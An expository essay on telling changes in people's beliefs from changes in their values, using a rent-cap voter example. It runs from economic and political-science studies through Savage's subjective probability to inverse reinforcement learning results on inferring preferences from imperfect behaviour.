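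Suppose a new listener's time is worth £20 an hour, and she gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour of music. After a year of concerts she gets two units from the same hour, so the price of a unit has fallen from £20 to £10. If the lower price makes her want 2.8 times as much enjoyment, she spends 40% more hours listening. In the model only her skill has changed, though an onlooker would say she had developed a taste for music.

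Heroin works the other way, because each dose reduces the euphoria the user gets from later ones. If a dose gives him half as much as it used to, the price of euphoria has doubled. Without any change in his tastes, a user who responds weakly to the price might settle for 71% as much euphoria, which takes 42% more doses.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a source of knowledge, "whether real or fancied". Someone who doesn't know whether berries are poisonous won't count them as food, and telling her they are safe doesn't change her taste for food. Suppose a product costs p per unit, and a buyer believes each unit provides an amount g of what she wants. The price that matters to her is p/g. An advertisement that persuades her that a cream works twice as well halves that price, even if the claim is false. The rent-cap voter who read the study fits this pattern, since she too changed her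 mind about what she would get.

The case where the voter simply grew attached to her neighbourhood looks harder to explain, because she learned nothing about rent caps. But she may have got to know the neighbours and the shops, and so get more company and convenience from living there. On this account, she wants company and convenience as much as she always did, and has become better at getting them there.

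The premise that such an explanation is available therefore holds up well, but mainly because a modeller has so much freedom to choose one.

### Are these explanations easier to test?

Changes in prices and incomes have predictable effects. For example, people generally buy less of something when its price rises. A change in taste could have any effect, and Stigler and Becker call unstable tastes a "convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has stalled.

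Their explanations yield predictions that don't follow from simply saying that someone's tastes changed. Taxes should reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods relatively little, and the use of beneficially addictive goods considerably more. Older people should adapt less to a permanent change in their surroundings, because they have fewer years to benefit from learning new ways. If the voter's attachment comes from knowing her street, such attachment should be stronger among long-standing residents and weaken when their neighbours move away.

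The advantage disappears when nobody measures the belief or skill that is supposed to have changed. The choice is then the only evidence for the change, so the explanation is no easier to test than a change of taste. Suppose the voter reads the study, turns against the cap, and still says it has a 0.7 chance of working. A modeller can propose that she has come to distrust the officials who would run it. If she denies this, he can always propose another belief that fits her vote, and since he allows for false beliefs, the facts about rent caps don't limit him. Stigler and Becker concede that information is extremely difficult to measure directly.

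Critics of fixed preferences explain just as little if they say that a voter's values changed whenever her vote does. We can test whether a voter holds a belief when it would affect more than her vote. For instance, a tenant who expects the cap to cause a shortage should want to sign a long lease before it takes effect. Values can also affect other behaviour, so the second premise is an argument for measurement, and it favours explanations based on beliefs only where beliefs are easier to measure than values.

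It doesn't follow that people's preferences are actually fixed, and Stigler and Becker don't quite claim that they are. They say that their thesis can't be proved directly and that economists should choose the approach that gives more useful results. That is sensible advice for someone forecasting cigarette sales after a tax rise. But a city council can't find out whether voters have stopped caring about affordable housing by using an approach that assumes their preferences are fixed.

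Stigler and Becker also hold that tastes are similar across people, but the fixed-preference account of voters doesn't require this. The voter and the landlord could have quite different tastes, as long as neither person's tastes change when the study comes out. Even Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

### Voters who follow their party

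This approach might miss changes in preferences that happen during elections. Gerber and Jackson (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences and the Study of Institutions*, argue that the electoral process can itself produce preferences, so they are not always fixed before an election. They present a Bayesian model of adaptive preferences and evidence on two issues. The relationship between people's party and their views changed between 1956 and 1964 on civil rights, and between 1968 and 1972 on the Vietnam War. Both changes coincided with significant shifts in the major parties' positions.

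Gerber and Jackson use "preferences" and "attitudes" interchangeably, and attitudes to a civil rights law or a war are mostly policy preferences in the sense used here. These can change while outcome preferences stay fixed. Katznelson and Weingast, in *Intersections Between Historical and Rational Choice Institutionalism*, similarly distinguish fundamental preferences, such as wanting to provide for one's family, from preferences that a situation induces. They point out that nobody is born wanting to be re-elected to Congress. People who want a career there come to want re-election because the career requires it.

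A small calculation shows how a voter could follow her party without any change in her values. Suppose she gives the rent cap a 0.4 chance of working and opposes it, because she values the status quo at 0.5. Then her party endorses it. She thinks the party would do this with probability 0.8 if the cap would work and 0.4 if it wouldn't. Her new estimate is:

P(works | endorsed) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.57

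She now supports the cap. Another voter has the same values and starting belief, but thinks the party would be equally likely to endorse a good cap or a bad one. His belief stays at 0.4, so he still opposes it. The two now disagree along party lines, although they want the same outcomes.

People may also change party to suit their views. If 60 of 100 Democrats and 60 of 100 Republicans support a civil rights law, and 20 opponents then switch from the Democrats to the Republicans, support becomes 75% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans without anybody changing their mind about the law. White Southerners left the Democratic Party in large numbers in the second half of the twentieth century. *Why did the Democrats Lose the South* (Kuziemko and Washington, 2015) uses Gallup surveys to investigate how far the party's civil rights initiatives, rather than economic development in the South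 or other trends, caused this.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps to separate changes in their values from changes in their beliefs. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, used such interviews to re-examine four cases in which campaigns or news coverage seemed to have made people give an issue more weight when judging politicians. He found little evidence that they had. Instead, some people learned where the parties or candidates stood, and often then adopted the position of the one they already preferred. This is good evidence that opinion can follow a party, but it doesn't show whether people follow because they trust the party's judgement or because they are loyal to it.

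Broockman and Butler, in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose*, directly tested how a politician's position affects constituents' opinions. State legislators in the United States sent letters to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. One study compared constituents who received a letter with those who didn't. Another compared letters that described the legislator's position briefly with letters that explained it in detail. The letters moved constituents' opinions significantly towards the legislator's position. According to Benton's *How politicians change voters' minds*, a letter with an extensive argument was no more likely to change someone's opinion than one without.

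Kuipers, in *The Effect of Politicians’ Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S*, distinguishes being persuaded by a politician's reasons from simply adopting the politician's position. Constituents who simply adopt the position may still be thinking about outcomes, because the position can itself be evidence. If a voter believes that her legislator wants what she wants and knows more than she does, his support for a measure is a reason to expect it to work, and an argument that she can't check may add little.

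The constituents may have had little basis for that trust. The WashU press release *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014) notes that constituents often don't know their state legislators well. That also makes strong personal loyalty less likely. A researcher could learn more by asking the recipients what they now expect the measure to do, and by telling some of them that the legislator hadn't studied it. People who treat his position as evidence should then give it less weight, while people who are merely loyal have no reason to.

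Some beliefs about civil rights are also hard to tell apart from values. *Congress and Civil Rights Policy* attributes legislators' new policy preferences to updated beliefs. If a legislator learns that a law keeps most black citizens in a county from voting, he has updated a belief about what the law does. If he already knew this and comes to believe that the law is unjust, he has changed his mind about how much that effect matters. Many people would call that a change in values, even though he would naturally describe it as something he now believes.

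### Institutions that shape tastes

People may also acquire values from the way they live and work, without anyone trying to persuade them. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviews evidence that markets and other economic institutions affect preferences by framing people's choices, changing what motivates them, influencing which social norms survive, determining people's daily tasks, and affecting how people learn values from one another. Bowles finds most of these effects plausible but admits that few are backed by evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

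It is hard to tell whether an institution has changed people's preferences, partly because institutions also change incentives. A fine for charging high rents will lower rents even if landlords care no more about their tenants than before. Bowles therefore looks at what people do in other situations. If landlords who have lived under the fine also charge less in a city without one, they may have acquired a new preference. If they charge as much as they can there, the fine probably changed only their incentives.

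An experiment that Bowles describes suggests that values can change quickly. In the 1960s, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. They never mentioned family or ways of life, yet they reported changes in people's attitudes on these subjects and in their abstract values about the individual and society. But the participants' beliefs about the best way to organise a work group also changed. Someone who has just found that cooperation works well may be learning how to get what she already wanted. The changes in stated attitudes may also fade once the tasks are over.

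Bowles also gives the psychologist Leon Festinger's example of a factory worker promoted to foreman. The worker now has to give orders, which clashes with the values he held before, and he resolves the conflict by adopting the values of other foremen. If he later returns to the factory floor and keeps his new opinions, although they no longer serve him, his incentives can't explain why. But he may have kept them because he learned as a foreman how hard it is to keep production going. Bowles's comparison across situations therefore separates preferences from incentives but not from beliefs.

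### Changes that are hard to classify

Some changes don't fit neatly under either learning or a change in values. One is a change in which features of an option a person has in mind, as when the woman choosing a cake thinks only of sweetness. Dietrich and List build a general theory from such cases. Let P(x) be the set of properties that option x has, and M the set of properties that motivate the person at the moment. Then:

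x is at least as good as y, given M, if and only if P(x) ∩ M ≥ P(y) ∩ M

The symbol ∩ picks out the properties that appear in both sets, and ≥ is a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. A person's ranking of the options can therefore change only if M changes. The theory also implies that if she starts to care about a property that neither of two options has, her ranking of those two must stay the same.

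Suppose the rent-cap voter has judged outcomes only by how affordable they make housing. Then a leaflet with a photograph of her street makes her consider whether the street will stay as it is. She already knew that either cheap housing or a shortage would change who lives there. The value she places on the status quo rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and she votes against the cap, though she still gives it a 0.7 chance of working. These numbers go beyond the theory, which only ranks options. Her ranking of affordable housing and a shortage should not change, because neither preserves the street. If that ranking did change, the leaflet must have done more than make her consider whether the street will stay as it is.

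Her values have changed by the definition of outcome preferences used here, though Dietrich and List would add that her deeper ranking has not. Reminding her about rents might easily reverse the change.

Evidence that politics often works like this is mixed. Political scientists use the term *priming* for a similar effect, in which people give an issue more weight because it is in the news. Lenz found little priming in his four cases. Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argues that the effect depends on how settled people's attitudes are. New information should often make settled attitudes matter more, whereas attention to less settled attitudes should lead people to change them to match their existing predispositions. Both papers concern political opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about how people rank outcomes.

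A person may also discover an outcome she had never considered. Suppose the voter hears that landlords might respond to the cap by turning flats into holiday lets. She gives this a probability of 0.2 and scales down her earlier estimates so that the probabilities still sum to 1, leaving a 0.56 chance of affordable housing and a 0.24 chance of a shortage. If she gives a street full of holiday lets a value of 0.3, the cap is worth 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and she still supports it. If she thinks such a street would be worse than a shortage and gives it a value of −0.5, the cap is worth 0.46, and she opposes it.

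Her beliefs have changed, but they don't determine her vote until she decides how bad holiday lets would be. She hasn't revised any of her old values. A defender of fixed preferences can say that she would always have rated holiday lets at −0.5 if someone had asked. That is hard to check, because asking her would have made her aware of holiday lets. A researcher could ask similar people who haven't heard about the cap, but that would show only what people like her tend to say.

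People know some outcomes only by description. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. Her main example is having a first child. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what it would be like for her, so she can't work out its expected value to her in the usual way. Having the child may also change the preferences she had when she made the choice.

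Suppose the voter, who has always had a secure home, loses her flat during a shortage and spends a year sleeping at friends' houses. She used to value a shortage at 0, but on the same scale she would now value it at −1. If she rescales her values so that the worst outcome is again 0 and the best is 1, the status quo moves from 0.5 to 0.75. She would now oppose a cap with a 0.7 chance of working, which she used to support.

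She may have only learned what a shortage is like, which would mean her earlier rating was a poor guess about something she already cared about. Or the year may have made security matter more to her than it used to. It could easily have done both. She might have guessed better after listening to people who had already lost their homes, but she would have learned how the loss affected them, and she might have reacted differently.

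People can sometimes foresee a change in their values. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called *mindset flexibility* determines how much weight they give the worldview they expect to have relative to their present one. Suppose the voter is about to buy a flat. She values the cap at 0.7 today but expects to value it at 0.3 as an owner, and she values the status quo at 0.5 in both cases. If she gives her future view three-quarters of the weight, she values the cap at 0.4 overall and votes against it now. If she gives that view only a quarter of the weight, she values the cap at 0.6 and supports it. Someone who saw her oppose the cap might wrongly conclude that her values had already changed.

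### A before-and-after test

To tell whether information has changed people's values, a researcher needs to measure their beliefs about outcomes separately from how they rank those outcomes, both before and after they receive the information. She should describe the outcomes in detail beforehand so that she can't redefine them later to suit the results.

The researcher measures beliefs by asking respondents how likely each outcome is with and without the cap. She measures values by asking them to choose between keeping the status quo for certain and a lottery between affordable housing and a shortage. She varies the odds until they are indifferent, which gives the value of the status quo. Because the question states the odds, respondents' opinions of rent caps shouldn't affect their answers. Finally, she asks how they would vote.

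Suppose four people give the same answers at first and all turn against the cap after reading the study:

| Respondent | Chance that the cap works | Value of the status quo | Vote | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, before | 0.7 | 0.5 | For | |
| Ana, after | 0.3 | 0.5 | Against | Changed beliefs |
| Beth, after | 0.7 | 0.8 | Against | Changed values |
| Carla, after | 0.6 | 0.65 | Against | Both |
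| Dina, after | 0.7 | 0.5 | Against | Something not measured |

Neither of Carla's changes would have been enough alone, so the larger one doesn't fully explain her vote. Based on her answers, Dina would be expected to still support the cap. She may have thought of an outcome that wasn't on the list, come to dislike price controls in themselves, or followed her party. The researcher should ask her about these possibilities instead of assuming she has a hidden belief.

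People's answers also vary randomly, and being interviewed may draw their attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. The researcher therefore needs a randomly chosen control group that answers the same questions twice without seeing the study. She could also skip the first interview for some people, to check whether it affected the results.

If people who read the study change their ratings of the outcomes clearly more than the control group does, that would be good evidence that their values changed. The change should also last for months and, as Bowles's argument implies, predict other choices, such as how Ana and Beth would vote on the builders' subsidy. If the ratings hardly change in a large sample, but beliefs change enough to account for the votes, fixed outcome preferences are the better explanation.

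To help with the harder cases, the researcher can let respondents add outcomes to the list, which would show whether they had discovered a new one. She can also remind everybody of the main features of each outcome before they rate it. If the difference between the groups then disappears, the study probably changed what people had in mind. A transformative experience is harder to deal with, because people's ratings before it may have been guesses. The researcher can ask them afterwards how they would have rated a shortage if they had known what it was like, but their answers depend on remembering what they used to care about.

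The answers can also mislead. A loyal supporter who has adopted her party's position may say she expects the cap to work because this makes her vote look reasonable. The researcher would then attribute her position to learning when it came from loyalty. Paying people for accurate forecasts could reduce the problem for beliefs, but there is no correct answer to check their values against.

The remaining ambiguity comes from how the outcomes are described. Beth's higher rating of the status quo may mean that she values it more, or the study may have taught her that a shortage involves more evictions than she had imagined. The researcher can specify the number of evictions and ask again. If Beth's rating returns to 0.5, her beliefs about what a shortage involves had changed. If it stays at 0.8, a change in values is more likely but not certain, because no description covers everything and Beth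 may not believe the number.

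## Why can the same choices come from different values?

The before-and-after test works by asking people questions. Learning people's values from their choices alone is harder, because two people with different beliefs and different values can make exactly the same choices.

Suppose a city may have a housing shortage next year, and two tenants, Erin and Fay, can bet on it. Erin gives a shortage a probability of 1/2. Rent would take most of her income in a shortage, so she would value a £100 prize at 2 then and at 1 otherwise. Fay gives a shortage a probability of 2/3 and values the prize at 1.5 either way. A bet is worth the probability of winning times the value of the prize:

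| | £100 if there is a shortage | £100 if there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Erin | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Fay | 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 | 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2 |

Both women think a bet on a shortage is worth twice as much as a bet against one. If each values a prize in proportion to its size, they agree about every other bet too, because the products always match. The observer of the rent-cap voter saw only two votes, but an observer here could watch any number of bets and never find out whether he was watching Erin or Fay.

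If Erin and Fay both learned from a forecast they trust that the chance of a shortage is 1/2, Erin would keep betting as before, but Fay would value the two bets equally.

The trick works for any number of states, where a state is a way the world might turn out. Suppose someone gives state s a probability π(s) and gets utility u(x, s) from result x in that state. Pick any positive number γ(s) for each state, then multiply the probability by it and divide the utility by it:

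π̂(s) = π(s) · γ(s) / E(γ)

û(x, s) = u(x, s) / γ(s)

Dividing by E(γ), the average of the factors weighted by the original probabilities, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, γ(s) cancels out and leaves π(s) · u(x, s) / E(γ). Every option's expected utility is therefore divided by the same number, so the options stay in the same order. Factors of 4/3 and 2/3 turn Erin's probabilities and utilities into Fay's.

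Because the factors can be any positive numbers, Erin's bets fit any belief that gives every state some chance. An observer could claim that she gives a shortage a 1% chance, as long as he also claimed she valued the prize at 100 in a shortage and at about 0.5 otherwise.

### Savage's convention

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and he derived a single set of probabilities for her from her choices. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, explains that these probabilities are unique only because Savage also assumes that a given result has the same utility in every state. That assumption holds for Fay but not for Erin, so Savage's method would give the right belief for Fay but wrongly attribute a belief of 2/3 to Erin.

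Savage's axioms exclude some people whose values depend on the state, such as someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains and the reverse when it doesn't. Her choices would show that her ranking reverses. But Erin always prefers a larger prize to a smaller one. She only cares more about the difference in a shortage, and the axioms allow that.

Karni calls the extra assumption a convention that no choice could refute. The example supports him, because Erin makes the same choices as Fay and so her choices can't show that the convention is wrong about her. The convention probably does little harm when people bet small sums on a football match. It is much less plausible for illness, unemployment or homelessness, which change what money can do for a person.

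Other theorists have tried to avoid the convention. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, let utility depend on events within Savage's framework. They accept that the probabilities are then not unique, and offer an economic reason for picking one set as the person's own. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* compares two other systems of axioms. One starts from an auxiliary probability that the theorist chooses arbitrarily, so it doesn't guarantee unique probabilities. The second system guarantees them, but they can differ from the standard ones even when the person's preferences show no sign of depending on the state.

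The trade-off also depends on the person maximizing expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that an observer can often recover both the probabilities and the utilities in general models of people who depart from expected utility because the odds themselves are uncertain. That helps only if the observer knows how the person departs from expected utility.

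Karni's own solution uses actions that change the odds, such as a diet that makes a heart attack less likely. Suppose Erin and Fay each hold a contract that pays £100 if there is a shortage and £200 if there isn't. For simplicity, assume a shortage matters to them only through what the money is worth. Erin values the payment at 2 in either case, while Fay values it at 1.5 in a shortage and 3 otherwise. Both still value the whole contract at 2. But if they could make a shortage less likely by campaigning for more building, Fay would have a reason to do it and Erin wouldn't. If a contract leaves someone indifferent to the odds, it makes her equally well off in every state. Once an observer has found such a contract, he can work out her beliefs from her other bets. This works only if the campaign affects her solely through the odds and the effort it takes. If Erin campaigns because she enjoys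 the company, the observer will wrongly conclude that, like Fay, she values the payment more when there is no shortage.

### Asking people what they expect

A simpler way to tell Erin from Fay is to ask each of them how likely a shortage is. Economists long distrusted what people say and preferred to study what they do, so they had to assume what people expected. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski proposed asking people for their expectations as probabilities and using the answers to test or replace those assumptions.

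Suppose a student decides not to go to university. A researcher may assume that she knows what graduates earn, and conclude that she doesn't care much about money. That conclusion no longer follows if she says she expects a degree to add almost nothing to her pay. In surveys, most people are willing to state probabilities, although many round their answers or say "50%" when unsure.

Paying people for accurate answers can discourage insincere ones, but it can also bring the original problem back. Suppose a researcher asks for the probability of a shortage, r, and later pays:

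£100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if there is a shortage

£100 × (1 − r²) if there isn't

On a paid question about the chance of a shortage, someone who values money equally with or without one does best to report her true belief. Erin believes the chance is 1/2, but the money is worth twice as much to her in a shortage, so she does best to report 2/3. Her answer, like a bet, depends on both her belief and how much she values the money. An unpaid question gives her no reason to misreport her belief, so it is better when the event would change how much people need money.

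### When people may also choose badly

Erin and Fay both choose well, given their beliefs and values. Real people also make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* how much harder this makes it to infer their values. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. They suppose that an observer knows her decision rule, so he can predict whatever she will do. They then ask whether he can work out what she wants.

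Take a single vote on the rent cap, by someone who wants either affordable housing or a shortage. A planner specifies how she would vote in each case, so there are four possible planners:

- vote for the cap whatever she wants
- vote against it whatever she wants
- vote for it only if she wants affordable housing
- vote for it only if she wants a shortage

Two possible wants and four planners make eight combinations, and she votes for the cap in four of them. She wants affordable housing in two of those four and a shortage in the other two. An observer who began by treating all eight as equally likely therefore learns nothing from her vote about what she wants.

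More votes don't help, because the number of possible planners grows with them. The general proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an observer can narrow down the reward function by watching someone act optimally in enough different environments, but this fails if he doesn't know how well she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a machine does on her behalf, there is a reward function it can't exclude under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

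When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that would work here. They measure how simple an explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Any explanation that fits must contain the person's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than that:

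- She wants nothing, and acts as she does by a fixed rule.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns a reward of 1, any other action earns 0, and she always takes the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build any of these from a record of her behaviour.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish the true explanation from its opposite. Suppose she wants affordable housing and is moderately good at choosing measures that bring it about. We can reverse both her reward function, so that she wants a shortage, and her planner, so that she pursues the opposite of what she wants. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer. A machine that chose this explanation would try to create a shortage.

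Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the behaviour, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. It would have to include the exact strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational. The claim about complexity is a conjecture based partly on the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory, but the mirror image doesn't depend on it.

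One possible reply is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language built for the purpose, the right explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and limit their claims to languages in which operations such as changing a sign are easy to write. The reply doesn't help an observer much, because he would need to know what people want before building a language that favoured the right answer.

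Another reply is that people infer each other's wants all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that too, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a few will be enough. For example, we might assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. That excludes the person who wants nothing and the one who pursues the opposite of her wants, but not the one who wants to do exactly what she does, since she always succeeds. To exclude her, we also have to assume that people sometimes fail.

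Working methods already contain assumptions of this kind. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, reported that they could determine preferences accurately even from behaviour that served those preferences imperfectly. They assumed that the observer knows what each action leads to, and that the person chooses action a with probability:

P(a) = exp(η · Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(η · Q(b))

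Q(a) is the total value of taking action a and choosing optimally afterwards, and η measures how reliably she picks the best action. Under this rule, called *softmax*, mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. Modelling a person who pursued the opposite of her wants would require a negative η. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis allow only positive values, so they exclude the mirror image from the start. Systematic mistakes remain a problem. If a voter's newspaper always exaggerates the benefits of rent caps, she will support them repeatedly, and a method that allows only for random mistakes will infer that she wants their actual effects.

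### When the model is nearly right

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that in the worst case, a small error can put the inferred reward function far from the true one. They measure this distance on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the two functions rank all decision rules in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most unrelated pairs are about 0.5 apart.

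For softmax and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead an observer to infer a reward function almost directly opposed to the true one. Suppose η is 1 and a voter values the cap at 0.01 more than the status quo. She votes for it 50.25% of the time, but would vote for it 49.75% of the time if she valued it at 0.01 less. An observer would need about 150,000 votes to be reasonably sure which side of 50% she was on. Mistaking her preference matters less than it sounds, because she hardly cares which option wins, and the scale used to compare reward functions ignores how strongly people care.

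The results about the model's assumptions are more worrying. Suppose a homeowner could insulate her house now and save £10,000 next year. She values £1 next year at £0.90 now, so the saving is worth £9,000 to her. She also values the warmer rooms at £50, so she is willing to pay up to £9,050 for the insulation.

An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.91 values the saving at £9,100. Since she won't pay more than £9,050, he concludes that the insulation has some drawback that she would pay £50 to avoid. A small error in the discount factor, applied to a much larger sum, leads him to think she dislikes something she enjoys.

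Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward function about as wrong as an unrelated one. The same is true of errors about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If the homeowner doesn't discount the future but thinks the saving has a 0.9 chance of appearing, the arithmetic is identical. A small mistake about her beliefs can therefore lead an observer to infer values far from her real ones.

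Errors about how random her choices are don't cause this problem. If the observer thinks η is twice its true value, he will infer that every difference in value is half its true size, but he will still rank her options correctly.

These theorems describe the worst case, because a single pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail the test. They don't show how often errors of this size would occur in practice. An observer can avoid some bad cases by excluding implausible reward functions in advance, provided he doesn't exclude the true one. For example, an observer who was confident that people like warm rooms would notice that something had gone wrong with the insulation. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of data.

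### Which assumptions restore an answer

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, calling it *dynamic discrete choice*. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare economists' methods with those of machine learning and find that the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including softmax. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new policy, such as a lower tax on cars, while engineers mostly want a machine to perform a task that is hard to specify, such as driving.

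Counting the unknowns shows why both fields need assumptions. Imagine a tenant who decides each year whether to stay or move, and whose tenancy at the time is either secure or insecure. An observer with plenty of data learns two numbers, which are how often she moves when her tenancy is secure and how often she moves when it isn't. He wants to know nine:

- her reward for staying and for moving in each situation (four numbers)
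- the chance she sees of having a secure tenancy next year after each choice in each situation (four numbers)
- her discount factor (one number)

Economists usually begin by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate the four probabilities from what happens to tenants. If he also takes the discount factor as known, he still has to find four rewards from two numbers. He can fix the reward of one *anchor action* in each situation, for example by setting the reward for moving to 0. That leaves two unknown rewards, which he can solve for exactly.

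He does it by working backwards from the softmax rule. With η set to 1 to fix the scale:

log(P(stay) / P(move)) = Q(stay) − Q(move)

He learns only the difference between the two total values from her behaviour. He gets their level from the anchor. He then subtracts the part of each value that comes from later years, which leaves the reward for this year.

An anchor is easier to defend in some settings than in others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang set the reward for quitting at 0. That seems reasonable for a story, which a reader can always quit. Moving house takes money and effort, and a tenant who gives up a secure home probably loses more than one who gives up an insecure home, so it would be hard to justify setting the reward for moving at 0 in both cases.

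A wrong anchor doesn't reveal itself, because the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. If r is the true reward function, β the discount factor and p the probabilities, then every function of this form predicts the same behaviour:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · Σ_s′ h(s′) · p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here h can assign any number to each situation. In effect, the formula adds an extra reward when the tenant reaches a situation and subtracts it once she is there, so the two cancel out over time.

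They cancel only while the probabilities stay the same. If a new law makes insecure tenancies secure, two reward functions that fit all of the tenant's past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour from then on. But if the council pays tenants a known amount for staying, in units that match the reward scale, the observer adds the same amount to both functions, and both still predict the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite research that identifies other predictions that hold even when the rewards remain uncertain.

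Observing the same person in different environments can replace the anchor. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover someone's rewards, apart from a constant, by seeing them act in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. For example, the observer could watch tenants who move between cities with different tenancy laws. The observer would still need to know what the tenants believed about each city's laws, and to assume that the move hadn't changed what they wanted.

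These methods can work well when their assumptions are roughly true. Google Maps improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24% by inferring travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Finding good routes on familiar roads doesn't require the true reward function, since all the functions in the formula above lead to the same routes. In a harder test, economists fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treated group would behave.

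Much less is known about people whose beliefs are wrong. One approach is to assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rust and three colleagues did this by studying where professional tennis players aim their serves. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which is reasonable because players clearly want to win. This assumption, along with some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, let them infer how likely players thought they were to win after each kind of serve. They argue that players depart from the best strategy because their beliefs are distorted.

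We can't assume we know what voters want. Suppose the rent-cap voter values the status quo at 0.5 and believes the cap has a 0.7 chance of working, when the true chance is 0.3. She votes for the cap. An observer who assumes her belief is accurate concludes that she values the status quo at less than 0.3.

Some newer methods learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without stating any probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods also assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened as what people expected. They add that relatively little work addresses how to tell whether someone chose badly because of false beliefs or because she couldn't work out the best choice.

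Each assumption or extra source of evidence buys the observer something different, and each can mislead him in its own way:

| Assumption or evidence | What the observer gains | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Results have the same utility in every state | A unique set of beliefs from bets | He mistakes a greater need for a stronger belief |
| People state their expectations | A measure of beliefs that doesn't rely on choices | Rounded or insincere answers distort the values he infers |
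| People can act to change the odds | A way to find bets that leave them equally well off in every state | He mistakes other reasons for acting for a concern about the odds |
| Mistakes are random and costly ones are rare | Values from imperfect choices | He takes systematic mistakes for values |
| Expectations are accurate | Beliefs from data on what actually happens | He takes false beliefs for unusual values |
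| The discount factor is known | Fewer unknowns, so rewards are easier to recover | A small error can reverse a preference |
| One action in each situation has a known reward | Exact values for all the other rewards, if expectations are accurate and the discount factor is known | The model fits past behaviour but can fail when conditions change |
| The same person acts in two different environments | Rewards apart from a constant, if he knows her beliefs and discount factor in both | He treats a change in values or beliefs as a response to the environment |
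| The rewards are known | Beliefs, with some limits on their form | He takes unusual values for false beliefs |

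## How can values be learned from people whose beliefs are wrong?

To avoid mistaking a person's false beliefs for unusual values, an observer can estimate both the beliefs and the values. This takes extra assumptions or data. The simplest methods also assume that the beliefs stay the same during the observation.

### Estimating beliefs and values together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred a person's preferences and beliefs from the route she takes to lunch. She walks through a small grid of streets with two doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. The observer sees her whole route and knows the map. He doesn't know how much she likes each place, which places she thinks are open, how strongly nearby food tempts her, or how random her choices are. He gives every combination of these unknowns the same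 initial probability, within set limits, then uses Bayes' rule to favour the combinations that make her route likely.

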